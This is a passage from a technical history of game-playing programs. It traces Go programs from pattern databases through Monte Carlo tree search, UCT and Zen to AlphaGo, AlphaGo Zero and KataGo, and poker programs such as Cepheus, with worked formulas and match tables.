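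The evidence for superhuman play was weaker in no-limit. Even with two players, no-limit has about 10^160 decision points, because players can choose from so many bet sizes. Researchers couldn't calculate exploitability for a game that large, and Bowling's description of his program fell well short of calling it superhuman. In multi-player limit, the University of Auckland's program Sartre won an event at the 2011 competition, but its opponents were other programs.

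Bostrom's claim that programs were only slightly below the best people at full-ring poker is harder to support. Loki, an early Alberta program, ranked in the top 5% of players in full-ring limit games on an internet server, but it "didn't stand a chance against experts", according to Card Player. The games used play money, although Rubin and Watson (2011) noted in *Computer poker* that opponents were usually strong at the higher levels, which players had to earn their way into. Programs had improved a great deal since Loki, but mostly at two-player games.

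Libratus beat four professionals at heads-up no-limit in 2017. Even then, Tuomas Sandholm, who helped create both Libratus and Pluribus, also doubted that a program could do as well against several opponents at once, according to Scientific American's *Humans Fold*. His doubt makes it unlikely that programs were already close to the best full-ring players in 2014.

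## Zen and other Go programs up to 2013

Go has no hidden information, so a program can look ahead as chess programs do. Programmers tried this for decades with poor results.

Chess programs look ahead by minimax search, which assumes that each side will choose its best move. Go has far more moves to consider, about 200 per turn compared with 37 in chess, according to *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go* (Gelly, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2012). Looking four moves ahead therefore means considering about 1.6 billion sequences in Go and 1.9 million in chess.

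Judging the positions at the end of the search was at least as big a problem. In chess, adding up the values of each side's pieces gives a useful rough score. In Go every stone is worth the same, and a better strategic position may make up for having less territory. Gelly and Silver (2011) write in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search and Rapid Action Value Estimation in Computer Go* that the effect of a move may become clear only 50 or 100 moves later.

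Programmers tried to supply this judgement by hand. Programs such as The Many Faces of Go relied on databases of patterns typed in by expert players, and on separate searches to work out which groups of stones were safe. These programs were often easy to exploit. In 1998 Martin Müller, a Go programmer and 5 dan amateur, gave The Many Faces of Go a 29-stone handicap and won, according to Nick Wedd's list of games between people and programs on computer-go.info. The best programs of this type eventually reached about 6 kyu on the KGS server, well below the dan grades.

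### Judging positions with random games

A Go position is hard to judge in the middle of the game but easy to score at the end. Monte Carlo programs therefore judge a position by playing many quick games, called playouts, from it to the end. They choose moves at random for both sides and count how many games each side wins. The only Go knowledge they need is a rule against filling in one's own eyes, the enclosed empty points that keep a group safe from capture. Without this rule, the playouts might go on almost forever.

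Bernd Brügmann's Gobble did this in 1993 but played at only about 25 kyu. Bruno Bouzy and Bernard Helmstetter later made the method competitive, and Bouzy's program Indigo won bronze medals at the Computer Olympiads of 2004 and 2006.

Random playouts are informative because a player usually wins more of them from a position that is easy to win. They can also be badly wrong. Suppose a move leaves the opponent with ten replies, of which nine lose and one wins. If the playouts choose the reply at random, the move wins 90% of them, but a competent opponent will find the winning reply. Running more of these playouts would estimate the 90% more precisely without correcting the error.

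### Monte Carlo tree search

In 2006, Rémi Coulom, a French computer scientist, found a way around this problem. Coulom, in *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, combined playouts with a search tree that grows as the results come in. Coulom's program, Crazy Stone, repeated four steps:

1. Selection: starting from the current position, the program follows moves that are already in its tree. At each turn it picks the most promising one for the player to move, until it reaches a position that isn't in the tree.
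2. Expansion: it adds that position to the tree.
3. Playout: it finishes the game with quick, partly random moves.
4. Update: it adds the result to the record of every position in the tree that the game passed through.

In the example with ten replies, the winning reply soon has a better record than the other nine. The program then selects it more and more often for the opponent, and the original move's win rate falls from 90% towards zero.

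Monte Carlo tree search broke sharply with the earlier approach. Plaat (2026) recalls in *Learning to Play* that researchers had learned to make sure a search tried every move, because a harmless-looking one can hide a deep attack. Monte Carlo tree search deliberately skips moves, but it worked much better than minimax in Go.

Also in 2006, Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published a rule for the selection step. It comes from a problem about a gambler who faces a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. The gambler wants to play the best machine but has to spend money on the others to find out which one that is. A Go program has a similar problem, since a good move may lose its first few playouts through bad luck. The rule, UCT (upper confidence bounds on trees), therefore gives a bonus to moves that the program has rarely tried:

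score = W/n + c√(ln N / n)

Here n is the number of times the program has tried the move from this position, W is how many of those simulated games the player to move won, and N is the total number of tries for all moves from the position. The constant c controls how much the program explores.

Suppose the program has simulated 100 games from a position with three possible moves, and c is 0.6:

| Move | Tries | Wins | Win rate | Bonus | Score |
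|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner | 60 | 36 | 0.600 | 0.166 | 0.766 |
| Side | 30 | 15 | 0.500 | 0.235 | 0.735 |
| Centre | 10 | 4 | 0.400 | 0.407 | 0.807 |

The program tries the centre next, even though that move has the worst record. If it loses the simulated game, the centre's score falls to 0.752 and the program goes back to the corner. If it wins, the score rises to 0.843 and the program tries the centre again. When its time runs out, the program ignores the bonus and plays the move with the best win rate.

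Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that UCT finds the best move given enough time. But finding it could take far longer than any real game allows, so programmers looked for ways to get good estimates from fewer playouts.

### What made the programs strong

The French program MoGo was the first to use UCT for Go, and its developers improved the playouts with a few simple rules. After each move in a playout, the program checks whether that move has left any of the next player's stones one move from capture, and if so tries to save them. Otherwise, it looks next to the last move for a chance to cut off the opponent's stones or bend around them. If it finds none, it captures stones if it can, and otherwise plays at random. These rules produce sensible local fights, though they don't find the best move.

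Coulom had a second version of Crazy Stone learn its patterns from expert games. It treated each move as a contest in which the expert's chosen pattern had beaten all the available alternatives, and used the results to give every pattern an Elo rating. The playouts then favoured highly rated patterns, so a pattern rated 400 points above another was ten times as likely to be played. The program used a larger set of 17,000 patterns to help choose which moves to add to its tree first.

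Better playouts don't always make a better program. If the playouts become too predictable, they repeat the same mistakes and the errors no longer average out. Complicated rules also take longer to run, which leaves time for fewer playouts.

Another improvement was rapid action value estimation (RAVE), which credits a move with the result of every simulated game in which the player made it, whether immediately or later. It does this because a good move in one corner of a Go board is often still good after a few moves elsewhere.

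Gelly and Silver illustrated this with a few simulated games. Black lost both games in which it played *a* immediately and won two of the three in which it played *b* immediately, so *b* looked better. But Black won three of the five games in which it played *a* at any point, compared with two of five for *b*, so RAVE favoured *a*.

These shared results build up quickly but can be misleading, especially in a close fight where one nearby stone changes everything. MoGo therefore combined both estimates:

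value = (1 − β) × direct win rate + β × shared win rate

One formula for the weight is β = √(k/(3n + k)). Here n is the number of simulated games that have passed through the position, and k is a constant. If k is 1,000, β is about 0.99 after ten games, 0.5 after 1,000 and 0.18 after 10,000, so the program shifts from the shared results to the direct ones as it simulates more games.

The developers tested RAVE on a 9-by-9 board against GNU Go, a traditional program, with MoGo running 3,000 simulated games per move. MoGo won 24% of its games without RAVE and 50% to 60% with it. It played 2,300 games at each setting, so the standard error is about one percentage point and luck can't explain the improvement. MoGo later played best with c set to zero, which removes the exploration bonus. Gelly and colleagues suggested that RAVE made the bonus unnecessary because it kept updating the estimates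 for all moves.

MoGo also started each new move with a record of imaginary games, based on expert games. If experts had usually played at the centre of a matching pattern, the move might start with six wins from ten. Real results gradually outweighed the imaginary ones.

More processors also helped, but searching on a hundred processors helped less than searching a hundred times as long on one. When simulated games run one after another, the program can use the results of all the earlier games to guide the next one, but it can't use the results of games that are still running.

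With these methods, programs soon began winning some games against professionals on the 9-by-9 board. MoGo beat the professional Guo Juan in a fast game in 2007, and Fuego beat Chun-Hsun Chou (also spelled Zhou Junxun), a 9 dan professional, in 2009. On the full 19-by-19 board, programs still needed large handicaps against professionals.

### Zen's ranks on KGS

The Japanese programmer Yoji Ojima wrote Zen, which went on sale in Japan in September 2009. Zen used Monte Carlo tree search, but outsiders know much less about its design than about MoGo's because Ojima kept the code private. Zen won the annual computer championship on KGS every year from 2011 to 2013, according to *Computer Go Tournaments on KGS*.

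Zen played on KGS under several accounts, with different hardware and time limits. It had reached 1 dan by about 2009, and in August 2010 it became the first program to hold 3 dan consistently. In June 2011, an account named Zen19D reached 5 dan. It ran a version that Ojima and Hideki Kato had developed to use several computers at once, in this case six PCs with a total of 26 processor cores.

Zen19D reached 6 dan in March 2012. In a Go forum discussion, *Computers reach 6d on KGS*, yoyoma (2012) reported that it had won 62% of its first 58 rated games at that rank. The standard error is about 6 percentage points, so its true win rate was probably at least about 50%, enough to keep the rank. Bostrom cited a different account, zen19.

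Zen19D played only fast games, which favor programs. It had 15 seconds per move and could exceed that limit only a few times. According to yoyoma in *Computers reach 5d on KGS*, programs typically lost about one rank with longer time limits. Kato's description of Zen19D in 2011 gave a similar estimate of 5 dan in fast games and 4 dan in longer ones. Zen19S, a slower account with 20 minutes per game and then 30 seconds per move, reached 5 dan only in January 2012, about six months after Zen19D.

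People on a server also have little reason to prepare for a particular opponent, or even to try very hard. Wedd warns that someone who keeps playing the same program can learn its weaknesses and improve by nine stones or more against it. This became harder, but still possible, with Monte Carlo programs, because their random playouts make their mistakes less predictable.

Zen also played slow games against John Tromp, a European 2 dan who had won a $1,000 bet in 2010 by beating The Many Faces of Go 4–0. American Go E-Journal's *John Tromp Faces a New Challenger in Shodan Go Bet Rerun* (2012) announced the match. Each side had 90 minutes plus extra time, and Zen won 3–1. This shows that Zen could beat a good amateur in slow games, but Tromp wasn't strong enough to test whether it was really 5 or 6 dan.

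### Handicap games against professionals

The table gives the main full-board games from Wedd's list in which MoGo, Crazy Stone and Zen played professionals, along with a few by The Many Faces of Go. Ranks are in professional dan, and stones are the handicap the program received.

| Date | Professional | Program | Stones | Program's wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2008 | Catalin Taranu, 5 dan | MoGo | 9 | 0 of 1 |
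| August 2008 | Myungwan Kim, 8 dan | MoGo | 9 | 1 of 1 |
| September 2008 | Kaori Aoba, 4 dan | Crazy Stone | 8 | 1 of 1 |
| September 2008 | Myungwan Kim, 8 dan | MoGo | 7 | 0 of 2 |
| September 2008 | Chun-Hsun Chou, 9 dan | MoGo | 7 | 0 of 1 |
| December 2008 | Kaori Aoba, 4 dan | Crazy Stone | 7 | 1 of 1 |
| February 2009 | Chun-Hsun Chou, 9 dan | MoGo | 7 | 1 of 4 |
| August 2009 | Myungwan Kim, 8 dan | The Many Faces of Go | 7 | 0 of 1 |
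| August 2009 | O Meien, 9 dan | Zen | 7 | 0 of 1 |
| August 2009 | Chun-Hsun Chou, 9 dan | MoGo, Zen, The Many Faces of Go | 7 | 0 of 3 |
| November 2009 | Kaori Aoba, 4 dan | Zen | 6 | 0 of 1 |
| July 2010 | Ping-Chiang Chou, 4 dan | Zen | 6 | 1 of 1 |
| November 2010 | Kaori Aoba, 4 dan | Zen | 6 | 1 of 1 |
| August 2011 | Kozo Hayashi, 6 dan | Zen | 5 | 1 of 1 |
| December 2011 | Meiko Tei, 9 dan | Zen | 6 | 1 of 1 |
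| March 2012 | Takemiya Masaki, 9 dan | Zen | 5 | 1 of 1 |
| March 2012 | Takemiya Masaki, 9 dan | Zen | 4 | 1 of 1 |
| June 2012 | Joanne Missingham, 6 dan | Zen | 4 | 0 of 1 |
| June 2012 | Chun-Hsun Chou, 9 dan | Zen | 4 | 1 of 1 |
| August 2012 | Catalin Taranu, 5 dan | Crazy Stone | 4 | 1 of 2 |
| November 2012 | Professionals in Tainan, 3 to 9 dan | Zen | 4 | 2 of 2 |
| November 2012 | Yongil Ha, 5 dan | Zen | 4 | 1 of 1 |
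| March 2013 | Ishida Yoshio, 9 dan | Crazy Stone | 4 | 1 of 1 |
| March 2013 | Ishida Yoshio, 9 dan | Zen | 4 | 0 of 1 |

The first win at each handicap overstates the programs' strength. Crazy Stone beat a 4 dan professional with seven stones in December 2008. But from September 2008 to August 2009, 8 and 9 dan professionals won 11 of the 12 games in which they gave programs seven stones. As late as June 2011, four professionals gave six stones to Zen and three other programs and won six of eight games.

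A single game can also make a program look stronger than it is, because the professional hasn't had time to learn how it plays. In MoGo's matches in Taiwan in February 2009, whenever both sides won at least one game, the human lost the first game and won the rest, as Chou did at seven stones.

Zen's two wins against Takemiya are more impressive than most because playing a second game didn't help him. *Zen Computer Go Program Beats Takemiya With Just 4 Stones* (American Go E-Journal, 2012) reports that on March 17, 2012, Zen won by 11 points with five stones and then by 20 points with four. The journal gave the time limits as 30 minutes each and then 60 seconds per move, while Wedd's list has three hours and then 30 seconds.

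Zen ran on four PCs for these games, again with 26 cores. MoGo had used at least 800 cores to beat Kim with nine stones in 2008, so most of the progress since then probably came from better software.

On March 20, 2013, Ishida gave four stones to the top two programs from that year's UEC Cup, a computer Go tournament in Tokyo. Crazy Stone won by two and a half points and Zen resigned, according to *Densei matches*. Monte Carlo programs usually try to maximize their chance of winning, whatever the margin, and will give up points to make a lead safer, so Crazy Stone's narrow margin doesn't necessarily mean that it nearly lost.

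From March 2012 to March 2013, Zen and Crazy Stone won seven of their ten four-stone games against professionals. With so few games, their true win rate could be anywhere from about 40% to nearly 100%, so four stones was probably enough to make the games even and may have been slightly too many. But in July 2013, Ping-Chiang Chou, by then 5 dan, won two more games at four and five stones against programs from a group that included Zen.

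Also, not all the professionals in these games were top players at the time. Takemiya and Ishida had both been among the world's best, but they were in their sixties, and professionals keep their dan rank as they get older. The result against Chun-Hsun Chou is a better guide to how Zen did against top players, because Gelly and colleagues counted him as a top professional. Zen beat him with four handicap stones in June 2012, but they played only one game.

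The American Go E-Journal also pointed out that Zen had beaten Takemiya partly by avoiding fights. A program with four extra stones can do this and still win, but with a smaller handicap it would have to take more risks. No program on Wedd's list played a professional with three stones or fewer on the full board before 2014, so nobody had tested this. Based on these results, the best programs of 2012 and 2013 were about four stones weaker than a top professional, with an uncertainty of at least one stone.

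## Neural networks and the defeat of Go champions, 2014 to 2017

The best Go programs of 2013 searched well, but they used fairly simple patterns to choose which moves to examine and fast, partly random playouts to judge positions. Over the next three years, neural networks greatly improved both move selection and position evaluation.

A neural network is a large formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Programmers train it on examples, changing the weights a little each time so that its output gets closer to the right answer. For Go, researchers used convolutional networks, which also work well for recognising images, and treated the board as a 19-by-19 picture. Early layers respond to small patterns of stones, and later layers combine these into larger ones. The network outputs a probability for each possible move.

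Maddison, Huang and colleagues (2014), in *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained a 12-layer network to predict experts' moves. Its top choice matched the expert's move in 55% of positions, making it about as accurate as a 6 dan human player. It beat GNU Go in 97% of games by choosing likely moves, without any search.

Playing this way worked less well against stronger opponents. The network won 47% of its games against Pachi, an open-source Monte Carlo program, when Pachi ran 10,000 playouts per move, but only 11% when Pachi ran 100,000. *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction* (Tian and Zhu, 2015) includes these figures in a comparison and points out that a network can predict most ordinary moves correctly and still lose by missing the one or two that decide the game.

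### How AlphaGo's networks learned

Several of the same researchers then built AlphaGo at DeepMind, a London company that Google had bought in 2014. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how they trained AlphaGo.

To build AlphaGo, DeepMind first trained a policy network, which gives a probability for each move. It learned from 28.4 million positions in games by 6 to 9 dan players on the Go server KGS. Training took about three weeks on 50 GPUs, graphics chips that run neural networks quickly.

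The most accurate version of the network predicted 57.0% of expert moves in positions not used in training, but took 55 milliseconds per position. The version DeepMind used in matches predicted 55.4% and took about 5 milliseconds. When the two networks played each other without search, the more accurate one won 69% of the games. When each was used in AlphaGo's search, the more accurate one won only 5%, because it was slower and left time to examine far fewer positions.

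Next, the researchers copied the policy network and improved the copy through self-play against randomly chosen earlier versions. Training made the copy's moves more likely if it won the game and less likely if it lost. This rewards some bad moves made in won games, but the errors mostly average out over more than a million games. After a day of training, the copy beat the original in over 80% of games. Without any search, it also won 85% of games against Pachi, which ran 100,000 playouts per move.

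The last part was a value network, which predicts the winner from a position. The researchers first trained it on complete KGS games, but it memorised the results. Consecutive positions in a game differ by only one stone and share the same winner, so the network could do well on the training games by recognising them. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on those games and 0.37 on new ones. To fix this, the researchers generated 30 million games of self-play and took a single position from each. The errors on training and new positions were then almost the same, at 0.226 and 0.234.

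One evaluation by the value network was nearly as accurate as a set of playouts by the improved policy network but used 15,000 times less computation.

### How the search used the networks

AlphaGo still used Monte Carlo tree search. When it added a position to its tree, the policy network supplied a probability P for each move. AlphaGo judged positions at the edge of the tree with the value network and with a fast playout, then combined the results:

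V = (1 − λ) × value network's estimate + λ × playout result

DeepMind set the mixing weight λ to 0.5, so the value network's estimate and the playout result counted equally in AlphaGo's evaluation of a position. The playouts used a much simpler move predictor, which matched expert players' moves only 24% of the time but took just two millionths of a second per move.

The networks also changed how the search chose its next move to examine. Here is plain UCT beside AlphaGo's rule:

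- UCT: W/n + c√(ln N / n)
- AlphaGo: Q + cP√N / (1 + n)

As before, n is the number of tries for one move and N is the number for all moves. Q, the average of the evaluations after the move, replaces the win rate W/n. The main difference is P, which gives a larger bonus to moves that an expert is likely to play.

The earlier UCT example had three moves and 100 simulated games. Suppose the policy network gives the corner a probability of 50%, the side 45% and the centre 5%. With c set to 1 in AlphaGo's rule, and the same averages as before, the scores are:

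| Move | Tries | Average | P | UCT score | AlphaGo score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner | 60 | 0.600 | 0.50 | 0.766 | 0.682 |
| Side | 30 | 0.500 | 0.45 | 0.735 | 0.645 |
| Centre | 10 | 0.400 | 0.05 | 0.807 | 0.445 |

UCT selects the centre next, as before, but AlphaGo's rule selects the corner again because the centre has done badly and was an unlikely move to begin with.

The difference is even bigger for an untried move. Plain UCT gives such a move an infinite bonus, so the program must try every legal move at least once. In AlphaGo's rule the bonus is cP√N, so the program may never try an unlikely move. This lets it look much further ahead along sensible lines, although it can overlook a good move that has a very low P.

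The search worked better with the policy network trained only on human games than with the stronger copy. Silver and colleagues suggested that this was because people consider a range of promising moves, while self-play had trained the copy to concentrate on a single best one. They still used the stronger copy to produce the value network's training games.

### What each part contributed

The researchers tested versions of AlphaGo that had parts removed by playing them against one another and against older programs. Each program had five seconds per move, and AlphaGo ran on one machine with 48 processors and eight GPUs. The researchers set the Elo scale by giving the professional Fan Hui a rating of 2,908.

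| Program | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo with all three parts | 2,890 |
| Policy network and playouts | 2,416 |
| Policy and value networks | 2,177 |
| Value network and playouts | 2,077 |
| Crazy Stone | 1,929 |
| Zen | 1,888 |
| Value network only | 1,655 |
| Policy network only, with no search | 1,517 |
| Playouts only | 1,457 |
| Pachi | 1,298 |

Any two of AlphaGo's parts were enough to beat Zen or Crazy Stone, but no single part was. Removing the policy network lowered its rating the most, by 813 points, while removing the value network lowered it by 474.

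The ratings are approximate. By the Elo formula, the version with the policy network and playouts should have scored about 80% against the version with the two networks, but it scored 61%.

The full AlphaGo program was much stronger than other Go programs, winning 494 of 495 even games against them. When it gave its opponent four extra stones, it still won 86% of games against Zen and 77% against Crazy Stone. These handicaps were slightly smaller than usual because AlphaGo, playing White, kept its 7.5 points for going second.

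AlphaGo's design contributed more to its strength than extra hardware did. A version running on many machines, with a total of 176 GPUs, was rated 3,140, which was 250 points, or about one amateur rank, above the version with 8 GPUs. With a single GPU and only two seconds per move, AlphaGo was still rated 2,181, well above Zen.

### The matches against Fan Hui, Lee Sedol and Ke Jie

AlphaGo played three formal matches against professionals, all without a handicap.

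| Date | Opponent | AlphaGo's score | Time for each side | AlphaGo's hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | Fan Hui, 2 dan | 5–0 | 1 hour, then three 30-second periods | Many machines, with 176 GPUs |
| March 2016 | Lee Sedol, 9 dan | 4–1 | 2 hours, then three 60-second periods | Many machines, with 48 TPUs |
| May 2017 | Ke Jie, 9 dan | 3–0 | 3 hours, then five 60-second periods | One machine, with 4 TPUs |

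TPUs are chips that Google designed for neural networks. After using up the main time, a player can keep playing as long as each move takes less than one overtime period. A move that takes longer uses up a period.

Fan was the European champion, and no program had beaten a professional in an even game on the full board before. The two sides also played five informal games with only the 30-second periods, and Fan won two. He was far from the top of professional Go, so the match didn't show how AlphaGo would do against the best players.

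Lee had won 18 international titles. Most of the Korean professionals whom Google DeepMind (2016) quoted before the match expected him to win. Yoo Changhyuk thought Lee would win easily if AlphaGo was no stronger than when it played Fan, but said nobody knew how much it had improved since.

Yoo may well have been right about the version that beat Fan, but AlphaGo had improved a lot since then. DeepMind had enlarged the networks and trained the value network on games AlphaGo played using its search, which were better than games played by the policy network alone. DeepMind later rated the new version 595 Elo points above the old one, which implies it would win about 97% of games between them.

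AlphaGo won the first three games. In the fourth, Lee played a brilliant move 78, AlphaGo made a mistake on the next move, and Lee won, according to Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016). AlphaGo won the fifth game after 280 moves.

With only five games, the standard error is about 18 percentage points, so AlphaGo's true win rate against Lee could have been from about 44% to nearly 100%.

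The next version, AlphaGo Master, provided much better evidence. Around New Year 2017 it played 60 online games against top professionals and won them all. A player with a 95% chance of winning each game would have less than a 5% chance of winning all 60, so Master's true win rate was probably above 95%. The games were fast, which favours programs, but Master then beat Ke, the world's top-ranked player, in three slow games. By then AlphaGo was superhuman by the strict definition.

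Ke lost the first game by half a point, but AlphaGo, like Crazy Stone, tried to maximize its chance of winning rather than its margin, so the game wasn't necessarily close. DeepMind's *Day 1* (2017) reports that AlphaGo used a tenth of the computing power it had needed against Lee.

### AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind published *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, which introduced AlphaGo Zero, a version that learned without any human games. It used one network with two outputs, a probability for each move and an estimate of who would win. It used no playouts, and apart from the rules, it was given only the positions of the stones and the recent moves.

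The network started with random weights and improved through a repeated cycle:

1. The program plays games against itself. For each move it runs a search of 1,600 simulations, guided by the current network.
2. Training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities get closer to the share of simulations the search spent on each move, and its estimate of the winner gets closer to the actual result.
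3. The new network plays 400 games against the best one so far. If it wins more than 55%, it takes over the self-play.

The cycle works because a search usually finds better moves than the network does on its own. Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 20%, but the search uses 60% of its simulations on that move. Training moves the network's probability from 20% towards 60%. The next search starts with a better network and can find even better moves.

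Training minimises an error that has two main parts:

(z − v)² − Σ π_a log p_a

Here v is the network's estimate of the result and z is the actual result, 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. For each move a, p_a is the network's probability and π_a is the search's. The second part is smallest when the two sets of probabilities are the same. (The full formula also has a term that discourages large weights.)

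After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games, it beat that version 100–0 in a match with two hours for each side. AlphaGo Zero used four TPUs, while the earlier version used 48. DeepMind then trained a larger network for 40 days, and it beat Master 89–11.

| Version | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | 5,185 |
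| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo that beat Lee | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo that beat Fan | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network with no search | 3,055 |

These ratings come from games between programs, so they don't show how AlphaGo Zero would score against people.

Most of Zero's improvement over the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee came from changes other than dropping human games. Master used the same kind of network and search as Zero and still started from human games, yet it was more than 1,100 points stronger than the version that beat Lee. Zero was only 327 points stronger than Master. When DeepMind tested the network design separately, a newer type of layer added over 600 points, and combining the policy and value networks added about 600 more.

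DeepMind compared learning from people with learning from self-play by training an identical network on human games from the KGS server. This network was better at predicting human moves, but the self-taught program, AlphaGo Zero, beat it within 24 hours of training. AlphaGo Zero learned ladders, long chases that can cross the whole board, only late in its training, although they are among the first things people learn.

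Training this way took a lot of computing power. Each search took about 0.4 seconds. If a game lasts around 200 moves, 4.9 million games would take one machine more than 12 years. DeepMind finished in three days, so it must have run about 1,500 searches at once.

### Zen and darkforest

Other Go programs adopted neural networks at about the same time, with far fewer resources. Comparing them with AlphaGo gives some idea of how much its success depended on DeepMind.

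Tian and Zhu developed darkforest at Facebook. They trained its network on four GPUs for around two weeks to predict the next three moves instead of one. Predicting three moves barely improved the network's accuracy, but it made the program win more games. The best version reached 3 dan on KGS without any search. With Monte Carlo tree search and 44 GPUs, it reached 5 dan and split two games with a 6 dan Korean professional who gave it a four-stone handicap.

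darkforest had a policy network, a search and a lot of hardware, but was only about as strong as the older programs. It had no value network, which explains part of the gap with AlphaGo. But even without its value network, AlphaGo was about 500 points above Zen and Crazy Stone, so the way it used its policy network probably mattered too. darkforest's search considered only the network's top three to five moves and chose among them by plain UCT, ignoring the probabilities the network gave them. Tian and Zhu noted that a critical local move might not be among those few.

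Zen was 6 dan before it had a neural network. By March 2016, Zen, darkforest and Crazy Stone all used networks to choose moves, but probably none had a value network, according to Uberdude (2016), in *Darkforest and Zen 3 stones vs Kobayashi Koichi 9p*. That month Zen and darkforest each played Kobayashi, a former top player, with three handicap stones. Zen won its game, and darkforest lost.

Ojima, Zen's programmer, couldn't afford to go further alone. In the forum post *Deep Zen Go*, pookpooi (2016) reported that the Japanese company Dwango had agreed to provide hardware and a deep learning expert, and that a University of Tokyo team would help. They hoped to beat AlphaGo within a year.

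They didn't manage that, but Zen improved quickly. According to computer-go.info, Chun-Hsun Chou beat it in August 2016 while giving it a two-stone advantage. By September, the new Deep Zen Go had reached 9 dan on KGS, according to the Japanese Go association, Nihon Ki-in (2016).

In November 2016 Zen played three even games against Cho Chikun, with two hours for each side. Cho won 2–1. The professional Michael Redmond said in the American Go E-Journal that Zen had played the opening and middle game of the first game at a professional level, then lost in the endgame. Cho, the world's best player in the 1980s, was no longer the best in Japan, but the European Go Federation's *Cho Chikun 9p defeats AI DeepZen by 2-1* (2016) still put him at a top professional level.

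In March 2017, Deep Zen Go finished second in the UEC Cup, behind Fine Art, a program from the Chinese company Tencent. The same month, Deep Zen Go lost to Mi Yuting and Park Junghwan, two of the world's strongest players, and beat Iyama Yuta, Japan's leading player.

Deep Zen Go played Cho on a single machine with four GPUs. Less than a year after DeepMind published its method, a small team with one corporate sponsor had gone from needing a handicap of three or four stones to winning some even games against top professionals. Most of the jump to professional level therefore came from the method, which anyone could copy. DeepMind's resources probably mattered more for getting there first and staying well ahead, since Master was winning 60 games in a row while Deep Zen Go was still losing to the best players.

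### Free programs and human play since 2016

DeepMind never released AlphaGo, but other programmers rebuilt it from the papers. In 2018, Facebook released ELF OpenGo, a free program based on AlphaGo Zero's method. Running on one GPU, it won all 20 of its games against leading Korean professionals, who had no time limit.

Facebook had trained ELF OpenGo on about 2,000 GPUs. In 2019 the programmer David Wu found ways to do this kind of training with roughly a fiftieth of the computation. Wu's free program, KataGo, became stronger than ELF OpenGo after 19 days of training on fewer than 30 GPUs, and volunteers have continued to train it. People have beaten KataGo by exploiting specific blind spots, but in normal play it is far stronger than any professional.

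It's hard to say how many stones stronger the best programs are than top professionals. In December 2019, Lee Sedol played two games with a two-stone handicap against HanDol, a Korean program, and won one. Two games by a player who had just retired are weak evidence, but they suggest that the best programs were then about two stones stronger than a top professional. KataGo has improved a good deal since then, so the gap may now be larger.

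People have also learned from the programs. During the 2016 match, the professional Song Taegon said that players were already reconsidering moves they used to think were bad. A year later, Ke opened his first game against AlphaGo with corner moves copied from it. One of them had been popular decades earlier and came back into fashion after Master played it.

A 2023 study by Minkyu Shin and three colleagues found that the quality of professional Go players' moves rose significantly after superhuman programs appeared. Shin's team used one such program to evaluate 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021, comparing each with the move the program preferred. Players also made more moves that nobody had played before in the same position, and these tended to be better than earlier new moves. Some of the improvement may come from memorising the programs' openings, but memorisation alone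 wouldn't explain why players' new moves got better.

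## Poker programs that beat professionals, 2015 to 2019

Poker programs overtook professionals in roughly the same years as Go programs did, first in heads-up limit, then in heads-up no-limit, and then in six-player no-limit.

### Cepheus and heads-up limit

Earlier heads-up limit programs grouped similar hands to make the game smaller, which left their strategies with weaknesses in the full game. In January 2015, Bowling and colleagues announced Cepheus, whose strategy covers the full game without grouping. The game has 1.38 × 10^13 information sets even when equivalent suits count as the same, about 240,000 times as many as the Alberta group's 2007 program could handle.

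The researchers computed Cepheus's strategy with counterfactual regret minimization, but the regrets and strategy for a game this size would have filled 262 terabytes. They compressed this data to less than 11 terabytes and spread it over the disks of 200 computers. They also used CFR+, their co-author Oskari Tammelin's faster version of the method, which never lets a move's total regret fall below zero. If a move's total has reached −50 and then starts to gain 1 per round, the original method won't try the move again for 50 rounds, whereas CFR+ has kept the total at zero and tries it in the next round.

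The computation ran on 4,800 processor cores for 68.5 days, or about 900 years on a single core. The resulting strategy has an exploitability of 0.986 mbb/g, which means that even a perfect opponent who knew the whole strategy would win less than a thousandth of a big blind per hand on average. Against the least exploitable program tested from 2010, such an opponent would win 135 thousandths.

Bowling and colleagues called the game "essentially solved" because a human lifetime is too short to reveal an error this small. Imagine someone who plays perfectly against Cepheus for 70 years, 12 hours a day, at 200 hands an hour. That comes to about 61 million hands. The result of one hand has a standard deviation of about 5,000 mbb, so the standard error is

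5,000 / √61,320,000 ≈ 0.64 mbb/g

To be 95% confident that the profit wasn't luck, the player would need to win about 1.64 standard errors, or 1.05 mbb/g. The expected profit is only 0.986 mbb/g, so Cepheus would still have about a 6% chance of being ahead after all those years.

Real people do much worse against Cepheus than the exploitability figure allows. Visitors to its website played more than 3.5 million hands and lost 170 mbb/g on average. To see how the better players did, the researchers ranked everyone with at least 500 hands on half of their hands and measured their results on the other half, so that the same lucky hands couldn't raise both a player's rank and the measured result. The top fifth still lost 87 mbb/g. Nobody knows how many of these visitors were professionals, but the exploitability figure applies to professionals too.

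Results against Cepheus also help in judging the programs that Bostrom would have known about. The 2008 version of Polaris lost 22 mbb/g to it, and Alberta's 2011 competition program lost 8 mbb/g. Cepheus doesn't look for an opponent's weaknesses, so a person who found some could have won more. But these losses are small against nearly perfect play, which supports the view that heads-up limit programs had caught up with the best people before 2014.

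### Why hidden cards make search harder

The same approach was impossible for heads-up no-limit, a far larger game, so programs still had to group hands and prepare for only a few bet sizes. A program that had prepared for bets of $100 and $200 would treat an opponent's $150 bet as one of those two.

In 2015 the program Claudico lost to a team of professionals by 91 milli-big-blinds per game (mbb/g), according to *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017). Researchers also found that a fairly simple attack could win more than 3,000 mbb/g from leading programs of the same kind, four times what the programs would lose by folding every hand.

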